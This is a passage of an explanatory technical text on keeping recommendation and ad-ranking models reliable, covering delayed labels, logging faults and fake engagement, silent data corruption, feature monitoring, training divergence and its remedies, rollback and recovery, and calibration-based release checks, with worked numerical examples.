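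Suppose a service shows a post to 1,000 people and 100 of them will eventually reply, but only 40 do so in the first ten minutes. If the service assigns labels after ten minutes, it counts the other 60 as people who didn't reply, and the model learns a rate of 4 percent instead of 10. A standard correction divides by the share of replies that normally arrive in that time:

eventual rate = early rate ÷ share already arrived = 0.04 ÷ 0.40 = 0.10

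Without the correction, the order of the feed can change because some actions take longer than others. Replies come later than likes, so the model underestimates them more. With weights of 1 for a like and 5 for a reply, post B led post A by 0.21 to 0.15. If the predictions for replies fall to 40 percent of their true value and those for likes stay correct, both posts score 0.12. The feed then ranks posts that draw replies lower than it should, although nobody has changed the weights.

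The hard part is finding out what share of outcomes has arrived, because changes in traffic distort the delays that engineers see in recent outcomes. Suppose 10 percent of people who click on an ad buy the product, half of them on the same day and half on the next. If there are 1,000 clicks on Monday and 3,000 on Tuesday, Tuesday brings 150 purchases from that day's clicks and 50 from Monday's. Judging by Tuesday's purchases, 75 percent of buyers buy on the same day, but the true figure is 50 percent.

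*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this at Kuaishou by comparing the purchases that arrive with the number the model expected from each group of clicks. In this example, the model expected 300 purchases from Tuesday's clicks and 100 from Monday's. The 150 and 50 purchases that arrived are each half of the expected number, which gives the right answer. In an A/B test on ads in Kwai, Kuaishou's app for markets outside China, the method raised revenue by 1.86 percent and conversions by 2.06 percent without slowing predictions. Kuaishou now uses it for all of that ad system's traffic.

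Twitter found a way to avoid estimating delays. Its system added every ad view to the training data immediately as a failure, and added it again as a success if the user clicked. For the post with 100 replies, this would give 1,000 failures and 100 successes, so the recorded rate b is 100 ÷ 1,100, or 9.1 percent. The true rate p follows from

p = b ÷ (1 − b) = 0.091 ÷ 0.909 = 0.10

The distortion is small for rare actions and larger for more common ones. If half of all viewers take an action, the uncorrected rate is one third instead of one half.

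In a one-week test, this correction raised Twitter's revenue per thousand ad requests by 54 percent over a model trained on uncorrected data. The test ignored advertisers' budgets, so the gain in normal operation was probably smaller. The formula works best when traffic is steady, because late clicks on older ads then make up for the clicks that new ads haven't received yet. When traffic grows quickly, the estimate is still too low.

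Tejera Vicente and colleagues split the waiting time into windows and train a separate prediction for each, using only cases whose outcome in that window is known. In the example, 40 of 1,000 people (4 percent) reply in the first ten minutes, and 60 of the remaining 960 (6.25 percent) reply later. The chance of a reply at any time is 1 − (0.96 × 0.9375), or 0.10 again. This method never counts a late reply as a failure, and the first prediction can use very recent data, but the second needs older data. In tests on past advertising data, the method was as accurate as an advanced method that gives late outcomes extra weight.

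Users can also undo an action after it has been recorded. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, a 2026 paper on online shopping, deals with refunds, which turn a recorded success into a failure. An unlike or a deleted reply has the same effect in a feed.

Almost all of this evidence comes from ads, where outcomes can take days. Most feed labels arrive much sooner, so the gains in feed ranking would probably be smaller. The exceptions are slow outcomes such as replies, follows and complete views of long videos.

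### Changed logging and fake engagement

Waiting longer doesn't help if the record is wrong. If a new version of an app stops reporting likes, its users may like as many posts as before, but the training data will show none. A continuously trained model will soon predict that these people will like almost nothing. The correction for delays can't repair this, because dividing zero likes by 0.40 still gives zero.

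Label errors last longer than feature errors. Once engineers fix a feature, the next request gets the right value. But after they fix the logging of a label such as likes, the model still reflects the bad data it was trained on, and they may have to restore an earlier snapshot or retrain the model on corrected records.

Some label changes are deliberate. If a team starts counting a video view after three seconds instead of two, the view rate drops overnight even though users are behaving as before. Meta says the sources of its ad labels can be unstable because its logging systems are complicated and traffic shifts naturally. Its many ad products also need different rules for what counts as a success.

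With fake engagement, the log correctly records that an account liked a post, but the account belongs to a bot, a program that imitates a user. Suppose 1,000 real people see a post and 20 like it, a rate of 2 percent. If 100 bots also open and like the post, the rate rises to 120 out of 1,100, or almost 11 percent.

A personalized model may learn that only certain accounts like such posts, which limits the damage for everybody else. This works less well for new accounts and for bots that copy the habits of ordinary users. The service can delete the actions of known bots from the training data, but a continuously trained model may have learned from them before anyone identified the bots. Strict deletion rules also remove the actions of some real people with unusual habits, so the model learns less about what they want. Even labels without these faults cover only the posts that the system showed,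 which biases the data in a different way.

### Processors that return wrong results

Some defective processors return a wrong number and keep running without any error message, rather than crashing as software engineers usually expect. This is called silent data corruption. Meta brought the problem to wide attention with its paper *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), and Google and Alibaba have reported it too. In one case that Meta (2025) describes, a single wrong calculation caused rows of data to go missing.

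Radiation can also flip bits in a healthy chip, but Meta puts that at about one fault per million devices, compared with one per thousand for silent corruption. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rate at Google. About 1,000 chips per million corrupted data silently, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 types of machine, and newer generations were not clearly better. For one widely used type, Google caught only 12 percent of the defective machines in testing before deployment and found the other 88 percent after they had gone into service.

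Estimates of how often such a chip makes a mistake are less certain. Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) noted in *Veritas* that there were no public data on how often corrupted runs happen in large fleets. Mitra and colleagues partly fill this gap with tests in which the median defective processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 51 days. For defective AI chips running training jobs, the figure was about one every 45 days. At the first rate, a fleet of a million chips with 1,000 defective ones would produce about 20 wrong outputs a day.

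Most silent errors would probably do little harm in a feed, where one wrong score may only move one post for one user. A wrong value in a stored parameter is more serious because it affects every request that uses the parameter. Meta says persistent corruption can affect thousands of users of a model's results and bypass privacy and integrity rules. For example, a wrong result in a safety filter could let through a post that the filter should have stopped.

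Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *PVF*, tested how an error in a stored parameter affects a model's predictions. They trained DLRM, a recommendation model that Meta developed, on public ad-click data. In each trial, they flipped one random bit in a chosen part of the model and had it make a prediction. They ran a million trials per part and counted how often a correct prediction became wrong.

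In the top layers, which produce the final prediction, this happened in up to 0.4 percent of trials. In most embedding tables, it happened in less than 0.0001 percent, because a prediction reads only a few rows and rarely uses the damaged one. With 128 flipped bits, the rate for the top layers rose to 40 percent.

The effect also depends on which bit flips. The model stores its numbers in a 32-bit format. Flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Jiao and colleagues found that this exponent bit was the most vulnerable. Meta used their measure of vulnerability to decide which errors its AI chip, MTIA, needs protection against.

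The 0.4 percent figure is an average over random flips. On a real server, a wrong bit in a parameter can stay until the server loads a new copy of the model, so one damaged server may rank almost normally while another gets many predictions wrong. The test also counted only errors that changed the predicted outcome, such as from a click to no click, but a much smaller error can reorder a feed. It simulated damaged memory, but many of the defective chips at Meta and Google produce wrong results when they calculate.

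Meta uses three tools to find chips that silently produce wrong results. Fleetscanner runs test programs on machines that are down for maintenance, and takes 45 to 60 days to cover the whole fleet. Ripple runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for processor cores on which ordinary programs fail in unusual ways, without running any tests. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms the test-based methods by 41 percent.

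Tests miss many defects because a chip may fail only with certain numbers, or at a certain temperature or voltage. *SDCs in the Wild*, a ByteDance study of 23 defective GPUs used for training language models, reports that standard tests miss over 60 percent of defective devices. A defective processor can give different answers when it repeats an instruction with the same inputs, and *ITHICA* (2026) uses this to turn ordinary programs into tests. In a trial on more than 3,000 servers, its checks found 39 percent more defective servers than the checks already built into the test programs, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs* (2026).

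A service can also check the model's calculations while it runs. Meta records the usual range of values for each neuron in the network and looks for values outside it. This takes a lot of computation, so Meta suggests doing it for a sample of requests. The check should catch a parameter of 10³⁸, but would probably miss a prediction of 0.03 that should have been 0.01.

### Monitoring features and labels

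Meta monitors the features of its ad models for coverage, distribution, freshness and consistency between training and live use. Each check catches different faults and misses others.

| Check | Fault it can find | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Lookups that return nothing | Lookups that return zero instead of nothing |
| Distribution | Seconds changed to milliseconds | Correct values attached to the wrong users |
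| Freshness | An update program that has stopped | An update program that runs on time with bad data |
| Training-serving consistency | Late events and mismatched code | An error in both versions |

If a feature's values get attached to the wrong users, every request still has a recent value and the overall distribution doesn't change. To find the error, someone has to compare individual users' values with another source.

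When Meta's system detects an abnormal feature, it automatically stops using that feature in production. This limits the damage, but a model that always had the feature in training may predict poorly without it, and removing an important feature because of a mild fault can be worse than leaving it in. Meta also measures in real time how the quality of each feature relates to the quality of predictions, which can help in deciding whether to remove a feature. Engineers can prepare the model by hiding features at random during training so that it learns to predict without them.

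Meta monitors labels for drift, a change over time in the recorded outcomes, and keeps its models from training on the affected data. Checks on calibration and on new model snapshots can catch some of the remaining faults.

All these checks compare new data with normal data, which changes constantly. Ktena and colleagues tracked the hourly share of Twitter's ad traffic that came from new campaigns, and the values of one feature over three days, and both shifted even though nothing was broken. Comparing each hour with the same hour a week earlier accounts for daily and weekly cycles, but not for an election night or a World Cup final. A fall in the reply rate might mean that the logging has broken, that replies are arriving late, or that people are replying less.

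False alarms add up when a service runs many checks. A service that checks 500 features in three ways every hour runs 36,000 checks a day. If one in 1,000 gives a false alarm, engineers get 36 false alarms a day and will soon ignore them. They can widen the alarm limits, but then small faults get through, and Meta warns that small errors can add up to a large loss if nobody notices them.

Many faults also affect only some users. If a feature disappears for one version of an app with 2 percent of users, overall coverage falls only from, say, 99 to 97 percent, which could be an ordinary fluctuation. Within that version, coverage falls from 99 percent to zero, which is obvious. But to see this, the service has to check every version separately, and perhaps every country and type of phone, and the many extra checks produce more false alarms.

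False alarms do harm even when no engineer has to respond. If the system withholds three hours of good labels because they look suspicious, the model goes three hours without learning about new posts and events. At Twitter, even a five-minute delay was harmful.

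## Continuous training and model divergence

Ranking models go out of date quickly. People's interests can change within minutes, and a post published since the last update has no trained embedding of its own. Most large services therefore train a model on old records, put it into service, and keep training it on new records as they arrive. But such a model can go wrong at any time, and each new version inherits the errors of the previous one.

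### What fresh updates are worth

ByteDance's Monolith is an early published example of a system that updates its models about every minute. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) tested how much frequent updates help, using public records of seven days of ad clicks. They trained a model on the first five days and tested it on the last two, updating it at different intervals. Their measure was AUC, the chance that the model scores a random clicked ad above a random ignored one, which is 50 percent for a model that guesses.

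Without updates, the AUC was about 79.4 percent. It rose to 79.66 percent with updates every five hours, 79.78 percent with hourly updates and 79.80 percent with updates every half hour. On this data, updating more often than hourly added little.

Short delays in training data seem to matter more in a feed full of new videos. In *Ekko*, Sima, Fu and colleagues (2022) describe the system that the Chinese company Tencent uses to update recommendation models for over a billion people. In a 15-day A/B test on short videos, they delayed one group's training data by 20 minutes. The group without the delay spent 1.68 percent more time browsing, and videos less than an hour old made up a 3.82 percent larger share of its recommendations.

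### How updates reach the serving machines

The machines that train a model are separate from those that answer requests, so every update has to be sent to the serving machines. In 2021, Meta still sent complete snapshots of the model, which took three to six hours to arrive, according to Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025). Each serving machine stopped answering requests while it loaded the new version, so Meta needed spare machines to handle its share.

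Monolith avoids this by sending, each minute, only the small share of embedding rows that training has changed. In Liu and colleagues' example, 100,000 rows of 1,024 numbers each come to about 400 megabytes, while the whole model takes up several terabytes. The dense parameters, which combine the rows into predictions, change much more slowly, so Monolith sends them once a day, when traffic is lowest.

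The live model then contains parts of different ages. Liu and colleagues saw no noticeable loss from this, and Meta found that fresh parameters matter more than consistent ones for many of its recommenders. Meta now streams parts of a model as soon as they change, which has cut the delay to about a minute. Kuaishou's generative models are an exception because they have to switch versions all at once.

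*Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, the early-ranking model for Reels, Instagram's short videos. The model's servers used to receive new video embeddings after about five minutes. Every hour, a full snapshot then overwrote them with older ones, a small accidental rollback. Since late 2025, the training system has sent its embeddings straight to the servers every 15 seconds, with a P99 delay of 21 seconds. In an A/B test, views of videos less than five minutes old more than doubled. Faster updates account for only part of this, since the new system also stores 50 percent more embeddings and can score videos that have none.

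The 21 seconds start when the training system computes an embedding, not when a user acts. Labels take longer to arrive. At Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, the model receives new parameters every 10 minutes, but the median time from a user's action to an updated model is 45 minutes, according to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026). This is partly because the system waits at least 15 minutes to collect the user's reactions. *CS3* (2026), a paper on retrieval models, reports that the whole loop typically takes 30 minutes to an hour.

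### Freshness against safety

Testing an update before release takes time, and the model in use gets older in the meantime. Meta lets its teams choose between three release methods. With the slowest, they test a new version for tens of minutes, then load it on 10 percent of the serving machines and monitor those for another 15 minutes. With the second, they cut testing to a few minutes and monitoring to one minute or nothing. With the third, they send updates immediately after basic checks and rely on a fast rollback if something breaks. Meta uses the slowest method for full snapshots, which can change the model a great deal, and the faster ones for small updates.

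Immediate updates make sense if failures are rare and short. Tencent's gain of 1.68 percent equals about 24 minutes of normal browsing a day (0.0168 × 1,440). If a bad update halves browsing for ten minutes before a rollback, the loss equals 5 minutes of normal browsing, so it would take about five such failures a day to cancel the gain. But if nobody notices the failure for four hours, the loss is 120 minutes, or five days of gains. The case for fast updates depends mostly on how quickly operators detect a failure. This calculation leaves out harm that browsing time doesn't measure, such as dangerous posts that a damaged model ranks highly.

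### How a model diverges

The worst failure of continuous training is divergence, in which each training step makes the model worse. *Understanding and Mitigating Training Instability in Large-Scale Recommender Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies divergence in a Google short-video recommender.

Training aims to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the loss for every parameter, and moves the parameters the opposite way:

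θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × ∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size.

Li and colleagues describe divergence as a chain of events that starts when a sudden change in the data, or an attempt to make the model larger, produces a very large gradient. By the formula, a large gradient means a large change in the parameters, which can make the parameters very large. Large parameters produce extreme predictions, and the loss explodes, sometimes to infinity. (The paper calls the parameters weights, but they are unrelated to the weights in the value function.)

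A model with a single parameter shows how training can diverge when the data change. Let w be the parameter's distance from its best value, and let the loss be ½aw², where a measures how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is aw, so each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. With η = 0.1 and a = 5, w halves at every step. If the data change and a rises to 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so the parameter overshoots its best value by more every time.

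| Steps after the change | Distance from best value | Size of gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 37.5 | 28.1 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 84.4 | 142.4 |

After 20 steps, the loss is about 11 million times its starting value. Training in this example is stable only if a is less than 2/η, or 20. Roughly the same limit holds for neural networks, as Tang, Drori and colleagues explain in *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (2023).

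They also explain why ranking models at YouTube diverge so readily. The data keep changing, so the models need a high learning rate to keep up, which lowers the limit. The models are large, which tends to increase the curvature of the loss. They also predict many actions at once using shared layers, so a bad prediction for one action can disturb the layers used for all the others.

Sometimes the loss jumps and then recovers, and the model ends up as good as any other. In a full divergence, the AUC drops to 50 percent, which means the model ranks videos no better than chance. This happened within about 200 training steps in one case that Tang and colleagues examined. Afterwards the damaged layer barely responded to its input, so the gradient was tiny, and more training can't repair a model in that state.

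### Where each remedy acts

Li and colleagues tested remedies for each stage of the cascade. Put together, they change the update rule to

θₜ₊₁ = P(θₜ − η × f(∇L′(θₜ)))

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit down to that limit, without changing its direction. If the limit is 1, a gradient of (6, 8), which has a length of 10, becomes (0.6, 0.8), so the step is a tenth as long. The gradient treatment in the experiment combined clipping with smoother activation functions and a layer that rescales values.

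P stands for limits on the parameters, but in the experiment this treatment limited activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next. If the limit is 10, a value of 500 becomes 10 before it reaches the next layer. The limit affects the parameters only indirectly.

L′ is a loss that reacts less to large errors. Li and colleagues replaced squared error with Huber loss for some predictions of amounts, as opposed to yes-or-no outcomes. For an error e and a threshold δ, Huber loss is

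½e² if |e| ≤ δ, and δ × (|e| − ½δ) otherwise

Beyond the threshold δ, the loss increases linearly, so its gradient stops growing. With δ = 1, an error of 10 produces a gradient no larger than an error of 1 does.

The table shows changes relative to a model without these measures. The gradient is measured before clipping. AUC covers two yes-or-no predictions. RMSE is the typical size of the error in predicting an amount, so a lower RMSE is better.

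| Treatment | Gradient | Loss | AUC, first task | AUC, second task | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient control | −63.7% | −3.6% | +0.05% | +0.19% | −0.13% |
| Activation limits | −19.6% | −7.2% | +0.03% | +0.06% | −0.09% |
| Huber loss | −66.7% | −62.5% | +0.21% | +0.38% | +0.16% |
| All three | −83.6% | −64.8% | +0.25% | +0.38% | −0.03% |

Li and colleagues then tried to make the model diverge, for example by raising the learning rate fivefold or using an unstable design. Models without the measures consistently diverged, while those with the full set completed their training. The measures also reduced clipping by a factor of 20 to more than 70 compared with ordinary models close to divergence. A reduction of over 28,000-fold under normal conditions comes from a comparison with models that had already diverged, so it is weak evidence about the safety margin.

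### How well the evidence supports the cascade

The stress tests are good evidence that the combined measures prevent divergence. The evidence that the gradient exploded first, then the parameters and then the loss is much weaker, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their aggregated data can't confirm this order in each episode. They report the change in parameter size for only one treatment, activation limits, which reduced it by 11.6 percent.

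The order could well be different. In the one-parameter example, the change in the data raises the loss and the gradient at the same moment, before the parameter has moved. With squared error, a large error also causes a large gradient, so the trouble may begin with the loss. Settling this would require recording all three numbers at every step of many episodes. The answer would help operators identify which number gives the earliest warning.

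The large fall in the loss is also hard to interpret because Huber loss gives a lower number for the same error. With δ = 1, an error of 10 has a loss of 50 under the squared formula (½e²) and 9.5 under Huber's, so the loss falls by 81 percent with no improvement in the prediction. The change of formula also shrinks the gradient. Some, and perhaps most, of the 62.5 percent fall may therefore reflect the new formula rather than a more stable model. Adding the other two treatments to Huber loss reduced the loss only from 37.5 to 35.2 percent of its original value, though it halved the remaining gradient.

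AUC doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on the order of the predictions. It rose by 0.21 and 0.38 percent with Huber loss, even though the yes-or-no tasks kept their old loss function. This fits Tang and colleagues' account of shared layers, in which large errors in one task disturb the others. The small rise in RMSE is also consistent with the change, because RMSE gives large errors heavy weight and Huber loss reduces their influence on training. The paper gives no margins of error for these changes, so the smallest ones may be noise.

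### The earlier fix at YouTube

Gradient clipping was already common when Tang and colleagues studied divergence at YouTube, but it didn't reliably prevent divergence. They traced the problem to clipping's use of the gradient's total length, which can change little when one parameter's gradient spikes. Suppose a layer has a million parameters, each with a gradient of 0.001, so the total length is 1. If one parameter's gradient jumps to 1, a thousand times its normal value, the total length rises only to about 1.41. A clipping limit of 1 then shrinks the step by less than a third, and that parameter still moves about 700 times as far as usual.

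Their method, Clippy, limits the largest change to any single parameter instead. For each layer, the training program multiplies the planned update by

σ = min(1, smallest value of (0.5 × |w| + 0.01) ÷ |planned change|)

where w is the current value of a parameter and the smallest value is taken over all parameters in the layer. No parameter can then change by more than half its own size plus 0.01 in one step. A parameter of 0.2 can move by at most 0.11, and if its planned change is 1.1, the whole layer's update shrinks to a tenth. At the critical moment in the case that Tang and colleagues examined, Clippy would have shrunk the update about 100 times as much as ordinary clipping.

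In tests on simplified versions of a YouTube ranking model, all three sizes of model diverged without any protection. On the largest, Clippy reached an AUC of 72.37 percent and ordinary clipping 72.27, a difference that YouTube considers very significant. Clippy also allowed twice the normal learning rate on all three sizes, while ordinary clipping allowed it only on the two smaller ones. YouTube now uses Clippy in some of its large models.

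Li and colleagues cite Clippy as one way to control gradients, but the gradient treatment in their ablation was ordinary clipping over the whole model. Their results therefore don't show how much activation limits and Huber loss would add to a model that already has Clippy. They would probably add something, since Clippy limits the damage from a bad gradient, while Huber loss can keep the gradient from getting so large.

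None of these methods distinguishes good data from bad. A logging fault that corrupts the labels can make the model's predictions less accurate even if the gradients stay moderate. Clipping can also slow the model's adaptation to real changes in the data, such as those caused by a major news event.

### Recovering a live model

When a live model diverges, operators usually have to stop updates, restore an earlier version, exclude the data that caused the divergence, and train on the rest to catch up. Each step leaves the model less up to date than it would otherwise have been.

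To detect harmful updates, Tencent's system sends less than 1 percent of traffic to a second model whose training runs several minutes behind the live model's. If the live model performs worse than this older copy, the latest updates are probably the cause. The comparison has to detect the problem quickly, because the copy will soon train on the same data. It is also poor at detecting gradual damage, which affects both models almost equally.

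Stopping updates prevents further damage from reaching the serving machines, but the model becomes more outdated the longer updates are stopped. Sima and colleagues also redirect requests to other models that still work, so users get a feed while the operators repair the main model.

Restoring an earlier version erases everything the model has learned since, including its embeddings for new posts. Tencent keeps a log of recent changes on separate servers, so it only has to restore the parameters that have changed. In a test, undoing one minute of updates took 6.4 seconds, while reloading the whole model took 1,157 seconds (about 19 minutes). Neither figure includes the time to detect the problem.

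The loss also depends on how often the service saves the model. Monolith's training servers save it once a day. Liu and colleagues justify this by calculating that one of 1,000 servers would fail every ten days, which would lose a day of feedback from 15,000 of 15 million users. A daily save is reasonable protection against a broken machine, but if the whole model diverges and the daily copy is the only one, the service loses up to a day of learning for all users.

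Many ranking models are trained with Adagrad, which divides each step by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. If gradients are normally 0.01 and the sum has reached 1, one gradient of 10 adds 100 to the sum and makes every later step only about a tenth as long. To resume training, operators therefore have to restore the earlier sum along with the parameters, or the repaired model will learn too slowly.

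If training resumes after a divergence with the same data and settings, the model may diverge again. Skipping the bad data avoids this, but the model also misses whatever was useful in it. Operators may not know which data to skip, because many divergences are hard to reproduce. In its 2024 post on ads, Meta reports that better tools for inspecting its models have halved the time it takes to find the cause of a prediction problem. If a high learning rate or an unstable model design caused the divergence, skipping data only postpones the next one.

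A service can also get stuck in a loop of retraining and rolling back. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a paper on machine learning in general, proposes a waiting period after each rollback. Strong evidence of a real change in the data can end the wait early if the new model was merely worse, but not if corrupted data caused the rollback. The service runs on an aging model during the wait.

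Catching up takes longer than one might expect because new data keep arriving. If the training system can process data at s times the speed at which they arrive, then

time to catch up = backlog ÷ (s − 1)

Here is an invented example with hourly snapshots and a system that can train at 1.5 times the normal speed.

| Time | Event | Age of the live model's latest data |
|---|---|---|
| 2:40 | The model diverges | up to date, but useless |
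| 2:50 | Operators stop updates and restore the 2:00 snapshot | 50 minutes |
| 3:20 | Training resumes without 10 minutes of bad data | 80 minutes |
| 5:40 | Training has caught up | back to normal |

At 3:20, the backlog is 70 minutes of data, which takes 70 ÷ 0.5 = 140 minutes to process. Ten minutes of undetected failure have therefore left the model out of date for almost three hours. The operators could instead skip the backlog and train only on new data. The model would be up to date immediately but would have learned nothing from those 70 minutes, which might be acceptable for a feed in which most posts are soon forgotten.

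Some newer designs limit how long an error can last. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes serving machines that make small updates and replace them every hour with parameters from the main training system. This doesn't help if the main system has diverged. *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (2026) describes a base model that learns only from complete labels. Each day, the system copies the base model, adapts the copy to the latest data using estimated labels, and discards it after one day of service. If the estimates are bad, the errors are discarded with the copy and the base model needs no repair, but the copy can't learn from anything that happens while it is in use.

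## Checking and releasing ranking models

A model that has diverged still answers every request on time. In 2021 and 2022, Facebook's feed ran without interruption for months while it gave prominence to posts it should have demoted. To catch such failures, a company has to check predictions as well as servers, both before and after it releases a model.

### Uptime and lost value

Meta's advertising engineers used to judge a service by its availability, the share of time or requests for which it works. Meta's *Improving Reliability through Data-driven Engineering and Culture Changes* (2023) reports that by about 2019 they could no longer tell what the business gained when a service went from 99.99 to 99.999 percent. That step cuts the permitted downtime from 53 minutes a year to 5, which can matter a great deal for one service and hardly at all for another. The engineers switched to estimating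 how much value advertisers lose in each incident:

total loss = loss per hour × hours until engineers fix the problem

By this measure, a fault that makes ads 1 percent less valuable for 30 days does as much damage as a total outage of 7.2 hours (0.01 × 720 hours), although availability doesn't drop. Slow faults also tend to last longer because they are harder to notice. Meta reports that in recent years, most of the loss from these faults happened before its engineers could detect them.

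### Calibration and normalized entropy

It is harder to put a price on a bad feed, so engineers measure the predictions directly. In a May 2025 post on Instagram, Meta gives the example of a golf fan whose request succeeds but brings up cooking videos. Instagram uses two measures to detect this. One is calibration:

calibration = average predicted rate ÷ observed rate

If users click on 2 percent of the posts they see and the model predicts 3 percent on average, its calibration is 1.5. The ideal is 1, but a model can reach that without being able to rank anything, for example by predicting 2 percent for every user and every post.

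The other measure, normalized entropy, shows how well the model separates posts that get a click from posts that don't. It starts from the log-loss, which is small when the model gave a high probability to what then happened:

log-loss = −average of [y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability of a click, and y is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. With a true rate of 2 percent, always predicting 2 percent gives

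−(0.02 × ln 0.02 + 0.98 × ln 0.98) ≈ 0.098

Normalized entropy divides the model's log-loss by this number. A model with a log-loss of 0.085 has a normalized entropy of 0.085 ÷ 0.098, or about 0.87. A value of 1 means the model does no better than the constant guess. The division is necessary because even the constant guess has a low log-loss when an action is rare, about 0.008 for an action that follows one in 1,000 views.

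Normalized entropy and calibration each reveal errors that barely affect the other. A model that always predicts 3 percent when the true rate is 2 percent has a normalized entropy of 1.02, hardly worse than the 1.00 it would get by always predicting 2 percent, but its calibration of 1.5 makes the error obvious.

Poor calibration can reorder a feed because the value function adds up predictions for different actions. In the earlier example of posts A and B, suppose likes and replies each have a weight of 1, and the model starts to predict three times as many replies as it should for both posts but still predicts likes correctly.

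| Predictions | Post A | Post B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09 | A |
| Replies tripled | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 | 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15 | B |
| Likes and replies tripled | 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33 | 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27 | A |

The model still ranks the two posts correctly by their chance of a reply, so its AUC doesn't change. The last row shows that an error that inflates every action equally doesn't change the order. A feed therefore mainly needs calibration to be consistent across actions, while an ad auction also needs the right absolute level because it combines the predictions with bids in money.

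An average can hide large errors. If the model predicts 3 percent for half of the users and 1 percent for the other half, and the true rate is 2 percent for both, its overall calibration is exactly 1. Engineers have to calculate calibration separately for groups of users to see these errors.

### Keeping track of a thousand models

Instagram runs more than 1,000 models. Besides ranking the feed, they select which comments to show, identify important notifications and predict whom a user might want to tag in a photo. Each use can have its own models for retrieval, early ranking and late ranking, and engineers test variants of all of them. Meta admits that the tools for managing them had fallen behind. Teams kept separate lists of their models or none at all, so an engineer who received an alarm had to find the model's owner and ask what the model did. The engineer needs to know whether a faulty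 model is an experiment, because engineers can stop an experiment and send its users back to the main model, but they can't switch off the main model.

Instagram's engineers therefore built a registry that records the purpose and importance of every model. Importance runs from TIER0, the most critical, to TIER4, depending on how serious an incident the model could cause. Teams have an incentive to claim a high tier, since it brings closer monitoring. To qualify, a team must have someone on call at all hours and prove that its model contributes meaningfully to critical business metrics. The metrics requirement may disadvantage models that mainly prevent harm, because their benefit is harder to see in business figures.

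The registry also stores a healthy range for the calibration and normalized entropy of each prediction, which engineers set by observing the model when it works well. A model counts as stable if all its predictions are within their ranges and unstable otherwise. This yes-or-no measure lets Instagram use the same alarm for very different models, but it is strict for models that make many predictions. A model with 60 predictions has 120 values to keep in range. If each strays by chance 0.1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the model counts as unstable about 11 percent of the time (1 − 0.999¹²⁰). The ranges therefore have to be fairly wide, so small errors can go undetected. A model that was badly calibrated when engineers set its range can also count as stable.

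A new model needs enough servers before it can replace the current one. Engineers used to copy a whole service and send it varying amounts of traffic until they found its limit, which could easily take two days. Now a program replays recorded requests to a copy of the model and raises the load until latency or errors reach a set limit. The launch system uses the result to calculate how many servers the model needs and what it will cost. Meta suggests that doubling the cost might be worthwhile if people spend 1 percent more time in the app, but probably not if they spend only 0.05 percent more.

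The system then moves traffic in steps of about 20 percent. If the old and new models each need 500 servers, switching all at once requires 1,000. Instagram instead adds 100 servers for the new model, moves a fifth of the traffic, removes 100 servers from the old model and repeats this, so it never needs more than 600. Automatic scaling alone wouldn't be enough, because the company could run out of servers halfway through, and switching back to the old model takes hours.

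Meta reports that Instagram went from a few model launches a week to more than 10, and that each launch now takes engineers over two days less. It also reports far fewer incidents from launches and says teams found problems in their models that they hadn't known about, but it gives no figures for either.

### Testing every snapshot

The stability measure detects faults in models already in service. For its ads, Meta also uses a system called Snapshot Validator to test each new snapshot before it receives traffic. The system runs the snapshot on recorded examples held back from training and approves or rejects it within the normal refresh time. In its July 2024 post, Meta reported that the validator covered more than 90 percent of its ad-ranking models and had reduced snapshot corruption by 74 percent in two years.

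The validator compares a new snapshot with others, because no fixed score separates good models from bad ones when the data keep changing. Meta's engineers had found that monitoring the data for shifts missed many bad snapshots and rejected many good ones. According to Meta, validation had prevented hundreds of millions of dollars in losses to advertisers by 2023.

A validator that compares each snapshot only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. If each hourly snapshot may be up to 0.1 percent worse than the one before, the model can get about 2.4 percent worse in a day without failing a test. Adding a comparison with last week's snapshot would reveal the decline, although an old snapshot also gets worse as the world changes. The validator also can't detect an error that affects its own test data. If a logging fault deletes likes from both the training examples and the held-back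 examples, a model that predicts no likes will score very well.

When a fault gets through, Meta's engineers use the Hawkeye debugging toolkit to trace it to a model, a feature or a label. In 2024 Hawkeye covered more than 80 percent of the models and other machine-learning components behind Meta's ads. A newer tool, an AI agent, investigates failures in Meta's recommendation systems. Meta's *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026) reports that the agent has handled more than 1,000 incidents, cut the time from detection to mitigation by 60 percent, and matches senior engineers about 80 percent of the time. At that rate, an engineer probably still has to check its diagnoses.

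### Shadow traffic and small trials

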